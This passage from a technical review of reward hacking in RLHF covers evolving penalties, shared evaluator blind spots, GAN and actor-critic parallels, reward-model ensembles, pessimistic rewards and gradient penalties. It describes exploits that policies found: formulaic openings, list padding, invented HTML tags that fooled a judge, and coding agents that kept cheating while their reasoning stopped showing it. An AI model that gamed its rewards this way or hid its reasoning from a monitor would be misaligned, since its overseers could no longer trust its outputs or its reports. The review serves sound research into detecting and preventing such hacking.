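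Training Gemma-3-12B with the hardened model as the reward raised its accuracy on Math500 from 76.8% to 86.8%. Accuracy reached 83.0% with the best competing process reward model and 80.0% with a reward for correct final answers. The hardened model still missed some errors, such as applying a theorem without checking its conditions. Juneja and colleagues suspect it missed them because their generator rarely produced such errors. A larger generator helped more than a larger reward model, which fits that explanation.

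### Dynalize: penalties written during training

A counselling reply or a short story has no reference solution, and the developer can't list every way to make one worse. An AI judge with fixed instructions is an unsafe substitute, because such judges can be made to overrate even empty answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that updates the judge's instructions during training. Dynalize keeps the reward model frozen and has no separate attacker. The policy is the generator, and a language model that reads its answers determines which behaviours are bad.

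Every five training steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the policy's latest answers, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their reward-model scores. It looks for flaws that the high-scoring answers share and can add one new penalty to a list. The flaw must appear in answers to at least two prompts, and a second check rejects penalties that overlap with existing ones. A smaller model, the judge, then checks every answer against the list. The policy's reward becomes

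r = r_RM − 0.5 · (number of penalties that apply)

where r_RM is the reward model's score. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled answer triggers it, and can return later. One penalty for overlong stories entered at step 25 and again at step 45.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and creative writing. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and an outside benchmark, MindEval, rated simulated conversations from 1 to 6. The creative-writing reward model was trained on people's preferences between stories, and the creative-writing benchmark scored new stories from 0 to 100.

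| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score, last 50 steps | Reward-model score, last 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The counselling replies averaged more than four of the penalised behaviours, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize.

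Opening a reply with "Okay" is harmless once but becomes a problem when most replies do it. GLM 5.2 reads many replies together, as in minibatch discrimination, so it can detect the repetition and turn it into a rule that the judge can apply to a single reply.

The evidence has gaps. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmarks. Two other language models regraded the counselling conversations and gave Dynalize a similar or larger lead, but Baldo and colleagues report no such check for the stories and no human ratings for either task. Dynalize's biggest gain in counselling, 1.14 points, was on a criterion that penalises formulaic replies, which many of the penalties target directly. Its gains on the other four criteria were 0.19 to 0.35 points. The experiments also don't compare Dynalize with a fixed list of penalties, so we can't tell how much the updating contributed.

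### Why retraining the reward model was not enough

Baldo and colleagues next used the discovered behaviours to repair the counselling reward model. They took high-scoring replies that triggered no penalty and paired each with a penalised reply to the same prompt. They added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 comparisons and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, rising from 78.5% to 78.6%.

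A policy trained against the new reward model alone improved on MindEval and then declined, as before. With Dynalize, the policy again did better. GLM 5.2 found 15 penalties this time, most of them different from the first set. The gains held because retraining had corrected only the old exploits, while Dynalize could add penalties for new ones as they appeared.

Two of the new penalties were for replies with almost no content, such as the single word "Night." Many of the original penalties had been for padding, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to score short replies too highly. A second retraining might have corrected this. One round of retraining was not enough in this experiment, but Wolf and colleagues' reward models kept improving over several rounds.

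Dynalize avoids retraining but needs a judge to check every answer. It also cannot prevent an exploit from appearing, because GLM 5.2 can write a penalty only after the behaviour shows up in several answers.

### Errors that policy and evaluator share

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that when a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. The survey cites two studies for this, but both are indirect evidence, because neither shows an evaluator learning to approve of the policy's mistakes. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of retraining shrank with each round. In the other study, developers trained coding agents with a monitor that read their reasoning. The agents kept cheating, but their reasoning stopped revealing it.

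But Dynalize could allow this. Suppose GLM 5.2 mistakes empty reassurance for good counselling. It would never write a penalty for such replies, so if the reward model also favoured them, the policy could produce more and more of them. Because GLM 5.2 grades the benchmark, it would report an improvement, and other language models with similar training might agree. These replies could also enter the retraining data as preferred answers, which would strengthen the reward model's error.

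Evidence from outside this loop could stop the drift. Juneja and colleagues' reference solutions provide it in mathematics. The auditor's human-preferred answers provide it only partly, because people chose them before the hacker's exploits existed. For open-ended tasks, people could compare some of the policy's latest answers, as in iterated RLHF, or check whether each new penalty describes something they dislike. Their labels would still be noisy. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' replies, even with a shared rubric.

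## What the cases share, and which stabilisation methods carry over

Beigi and colleagues train their auditor on a buffer of old answers and pause its training whenever it is ahead of the hacker. Both methods were in use by 2016, buffers in reinforcement learning and pausing a network that got too strong in GANs. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, compared the two fields' techniques and explained why they overlap.

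### A GAN as an actor-critic method

Actor-critic methods train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic learns to predict the reward the actor's actions will bring. In the versions closest to GANs, the actor learns only from the critic's predictions, as a generator learns only from its discriminator.

Pfau and Vinyals invented an environment that turns a GAN into an actor-critic method. The actor's action is to set every pixel of an image. The environment then picks at random between this image and a real one and gives the critic the chosen image. The reward is 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's. The best prediction of the reward is therefore the probability that the image is real, which is what a discriminator estimates. The setup needs a few adjustments to match a GAN fully. The actor must not have access to the real image, because it could copy that image. The critic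 uses the GAN's loss instead of the usual squared error, and the actor skips its update when the environment shows a real image.

Chance alone decides the reward, so every actor averages 0.5 regardless of its output. The critic cannot learn that the reward is random, because its examples show only that some features are associated with reward. When the actor shifts its output towards those features, the true reward does not change, and the critic soon lowers the reward it predicts for them. This is why the two networks work against each other in a GAN, while their objectives are compatible in most actor-critic methods.

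A language model's answers affect the true reward, so a rise in a reward model's score can partly reflect better answers. The rest comes from features that were correlated with good answers in the training comparisons but don't make an answer good. A frozen reward model can't be corrected to stop rewarding these features, as a co-trained discriminator can.

Pfau and Vinyals also listed nine methods for stabilising training and noted which had been used for GANs, for actor-critic methods, or for both. Researchers in both fields had success with pausing one network's training and with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals. Only GAN researchers used minibatch discrimination, label smoothing (training towards 0.9 instead of 1, for example) and a penalty on weights that stray from their past average. The remaining four were used only by actor-critic researchers, and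 included replay buffers and bonuses for varied actions as well as two more specialised techniques.

Pfau and Vinyals tried a replay buffer on GANs, and it failed to produce the correct distribution even in simple cases. One likely reason is the overshoot described earlier for distillation with old answers. But a buffer improved Apple's eye images in the same year, and persistent negatives later improved distilled language models. Those two projects, like reward-model development, needed better outputs rather than an exact match to a distribution, so the failed experiment is only weak evidence against keeping old comparisons.

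### Differences that decide whether a method transfers

Preference labels cost money and are noisy, whereas a GAN gets correct labels for free. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put the usual agreement between annotators at 60% to 75% in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Methods that need new labels after every update can therefore only carry over in a slower form, with the evaluator frozen between rounds of labelling. Methods that get more out of existing labels, such as buffers and augmentation, become more valuable.

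A GAN also has samples of its target, but developers often want a language model to write better than anything written so far, and there are no samples of such writing. A discriminator still works well when good examples exist, such as a teacher's answers or real songs, but it penalises a policy for surpassing them.

GAN training has a natural stopping point, because even the best discriminator can only guess once the generator matches its data. Discriminator accuracy is a rough guide to when to stop, although it was misleading in *KlaskTron-IL*. A reward model's score has no such stopping point, so developers need fresh judgements from outside the training loop to decide when to stop.

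Some GAN methods change how the discriminator learns, for example by penalising its gradients or slowing its updates. A developer can't apply these to a prompted AI judge, which isn't learning, and can change only its instructions and what it reads. But a judge already has knowledge that a discriminator would have to learn from scratch, which probably explains GPT-5.2's advantage over GAD's discriminator in mathematics.

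### Eight methods and their counterparts

In the table, "tested" means that someone trained a language model against a reward model or judge that used the method. "Partly tested" means that the evidence comes from robots, images or a close variant.

| Method | Failure it addresses | Counterpart for reward models or judges | Evidence there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on current outputs | A frozen evaluator keeps rewarding the same flaw | New comparisons of the policy's latest answers | Tested: reduces over-optimisation, but by less each round |
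| Keeping old outputs | The evaluator forgets flaws that the policy has dropped | Pooling comparisons from every round | Tested: the best way of handling data in iterated RLHF |
| Smoothness penalties | The score is flat or changes abruptly | A limit on how fast a reward model's score changes between similar answers | Untested in this form: only related penalties |
| Augmentation | The evaluator memorises its training examples | Edited or attacked answers in the reward model's training data | Tested: makes reward models harder to exploit |
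| Limiting what the evaluator sees | The evaluator relies on irrelevant features | Removing irrelevant content before scoring | Partly tested: worked for a robot reward model |
| Balancing update speeds | One network gets too far ahead | Updating the evaluator only after suspiciously high scores | Partly tested: an image preference model and a language-model auditor |
| Treating policy data as unlabelled | The evaluator penalises good outputs | Not counting every new answer as a bad example | Partly tested: robot reward models and one distillation method |
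| Anchoring to data | Outputs drift away from anything realistic | A discriminator or an imitation loss alongside the reward | Tested: mostly helpful, but limits originality |

Anchoring a policy to a reference model is more common than anchoring it to data. Lambert writes that most RLHF systems in 2026 still use a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. Of the methods carried over from GANs, augmentation has changed the most. Developers of image GANs alter training pictures at random, whereas reward-model developers look for alterations that fool the current model. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), for example, describes a method that automatically finds a reward model's failures and adds them to the model's training data.

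### Ensembles of reward models

The methods in the table change one evaluator. Developers can also train several and combine their scores, in the hope that a policy cannot fool them all at once. Coste and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of people. They trained five small proxy models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, and in some experiments flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five scores in three ways:

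- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement

Suppose four models score an answer at 2 and the fifth scores it at −3. The mean is 1, the lowest score is −3, and the third rule with λ = 0.5 gives −1. An answer that all five score at 0.8 gets 0.8 under every rule, so the disputed answer ranks higher only under the mean. If all five models wrongly score a bad answer at 2, it gets 2 under every rule.

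With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation up to 12,500 answers per prompt, but the mean did when labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Over-optimisation was harder to remove in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules only reduced it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which barely lowered quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably. Ensembles also helped when the reward models were larger or were trained on more data.

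Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more, so they made a weaker ensemble. On a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling with a single large reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining to 90%.

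Pretraining the ensemble members separately still left some exploits in place. In a dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%, although lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all make the same mistake far from the training data.

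Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors matter. If J evaluators have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would produce less than one such case. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

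Optimising against the combined score makes its remaining error worse. If that error has variance v and extreme errors are rare enough, the top score among K answers overstates that answer's quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant bias. For K = 1,000 and judges whose errors each have a variance of 1, this limit is 3.7 for one judge, 2.5 for nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391, and 1.2 for nine independent judges.

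Disagreement between judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by one point, their scores are the same as if the answer were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that only outside evidence or further assumptions can distinguish the two cases. The same limit applies to Adv-RM's two reward models.

They also compared six ways of using five real evaluators to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Choosing by the plain mean gave a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single evaluators. No other rule clearly beat the mean, including the two cautious ones that Coste and colleagues recommend. But the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so this test could easily miss a real difference.

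The compute an ensemble needs is another obstacle. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions that need less, in which the members share most of their weights or the developer averages several models into one. Results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a drawback, because models that have more in common are likely to share more errors.

### Pessimistic rewards

An ensemble contains only the reward models that someone happened to train. A more cautious approach considers every reward function that fits the human comparisons reasonably well and trains the policy against the least favourable one. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, choose the policy π that maximises the lowest value, over all reward functions r, of

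η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r)

E_π[r] is the policy's average reward, and E_base[r] is the average reward of some baseline answers, such as those people preferred. L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, and η sets the balance. The adversarial reward function can score the policy's answers low, but this raises L(r) if people's choices contradict those scores. Where there are no comparisons, low scores don't raise L(r), so an unfamiliar answer cannot get a high reward by accident.

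The first two terms are those of a Wasserstein GAN, but human comparisons, rather than a slope limit, restrain the reward function.

Nobody has to train this adversary. Under certain conditions on the set of reward functions, the order of maximising and minimising doesn't matter. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then allows Liu and colleagues to replace r with β · log(π/π_ref), and the whole problem becomes a single loss for the policy:

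L(β · log(π/π_ref)) + ηβ · E_base[−log π(y | x)]

The first term is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The second is an ordinary imitation loss on the baseline answers. It equals KL(base ‖ π) plus a constant, so pessimism about the reward amounts to keeping the policy close to the baseline data.

A small example shows why DPO needs the imitation term. Suppose there are three possible answers, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison says that a beats b. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the policy never gives b. The loss is the same however the policy divides its answers between a and c, so the policy may give c, the worst answer, half the time. Adding the imitation term, −log π(a), means the loss is lowest only when the policy always gives a.

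Liu and colleagues prove that their policy falls short of any competing policy by at most an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the functions considered and that the comparisons cover the competitor's answers, but they need not cover every bad answer. The bound is very loose because it contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the highest possible reward. With R = 5, it guarantees nothing without more than seven million comparisons, and their larger data set had about 60,000 prompts.

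In practice the gains were small. GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers to DPO's in 56% of 150 comparisons with one 7-billion-parameter model and 54% with another, margins that could be due to chance. The new method also scored higher on two public benchmarks, with gains of 0.15 to 2.1 percentage points on the length-adjusted one. Liu and colleagues present the higher probability of the preferred answers as a sign of less over-optimisation, but the imitation term raises that probability directly.

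Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, keep the reward model and question only its last layer. This layer multiplies an answer's features e by a set of weights to get the score. The possible error in the score is proportional to

√(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where M summarises the features of all the answers in the training comparisons. The estimate is large for answers unlike those, and it requires no second model.

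Their method, AdvPO, looks for the set of reward-model weights, within the plausible range, that is worst for the policy's answers as a whole. This is less pessimistic than penalising each answer for its own uncertainty. Suppose the reward model may overrate either of two answers by 0.5, but overrating one would mean underrating the other by the same amount. Penalising each answer separately subtracts 0.5 from both scores. If the policy gives the two answers equally often, AdvPO subtracts nothing, because the errors cancel.

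With GPT-4 and people as judges, AdvPO's summaries won 75% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 18%. Against PPO with a penalty based on three smaller reward models, AdvPO won 77% and lost 20%. AdvPO also measures its reward relative to good reference summaries, and when PPO received the same references, AdvPO's lead shrank to 55% wins and 39% losses. Much of the improvement on this task therefore came from the references, which are another form of anchoring to data. The references made little difference on a dialogue task where they were poorer, and AdvPO beat PPO there by 31% to 20%.

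*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also tries to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, by looking for the best policy within the range of the training data. It reports less over-optimisation than with the comparison methods.

### Smoothness penalties

Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation did more than almost anything else to stabilise GANs, but no trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested either in training a language reward model. The closest is Tamber and colleagues' hardening method, which slightly perturbs the numbers that represent each word.

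These smoothness penalties may help less with reward models than with GANs. Unlike an image generator, a policy trained by policy gradient doesn't need the slope of the score. Text also has no obvious measure of distance, and a good reward model sometimes has to change its score abruptly, for example when someone inserts the word "not" or changes one digit in a solution. These arguments aren't decisive, because smoothness penalties did help simulated robots that learned by policy gradient.

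*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) scores an answer after every token and penalises large changes from one token to the next. This makes the scores less noisy within an answer but does not limit how much the scores of two similar answers can differ. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) is closer to GAN practice. Its image generator follows the reward model's gradient, and the method flattens the reward by perturbing both the image and the reward model's weights. The paper reports less reward hacking, but the method requires a generator that can use the reward model's gradient.

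The most thorough experiments put the penalty on the policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits are often narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change to the policy would lose most of the gain. They therefore maximise

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the policy's average reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ is the penalty's strength. The penalty favours broad plateaus over narrow peaks. To estimate its effect, the training program calculates the gradient, takes a tiny step along it, and calculates the gradient again. In one set-up this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when writing the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

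The table shows results for one policy trained against a reward model and another trained against an AI judge on school mathematics problems.

| Training | Wins against reference answers (3B policy, reward model) | Correct answers (1.5B policy, AI judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2% | 67.8% |

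Without a penalty, the policy in the last column almost stopped solving problems. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the answers filled up with brackets and invented HTML tags that fooled the judge, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The gradient penalty prevented this, but a program that checked answers directly still produced better results, reaching 72.9% without any penalty.

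The theory may also explain why much of the improvement in the 2025 study of reweighted comparisons came from resetting the reference point of the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues now find that long training between resets moves the policy into flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. On a summarisation task, resets raised a small policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%.

Their proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually, and neither assumption clearly holds for text. They also warn that the penalty could steer a policy towards an error that is broad and flat. They did not observe this, but the exploits that survived Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles are plausible examples. A reward model that favours long answers does so across a wide range of wording, so a policy can change a great deal and still receive the undeserved reward.
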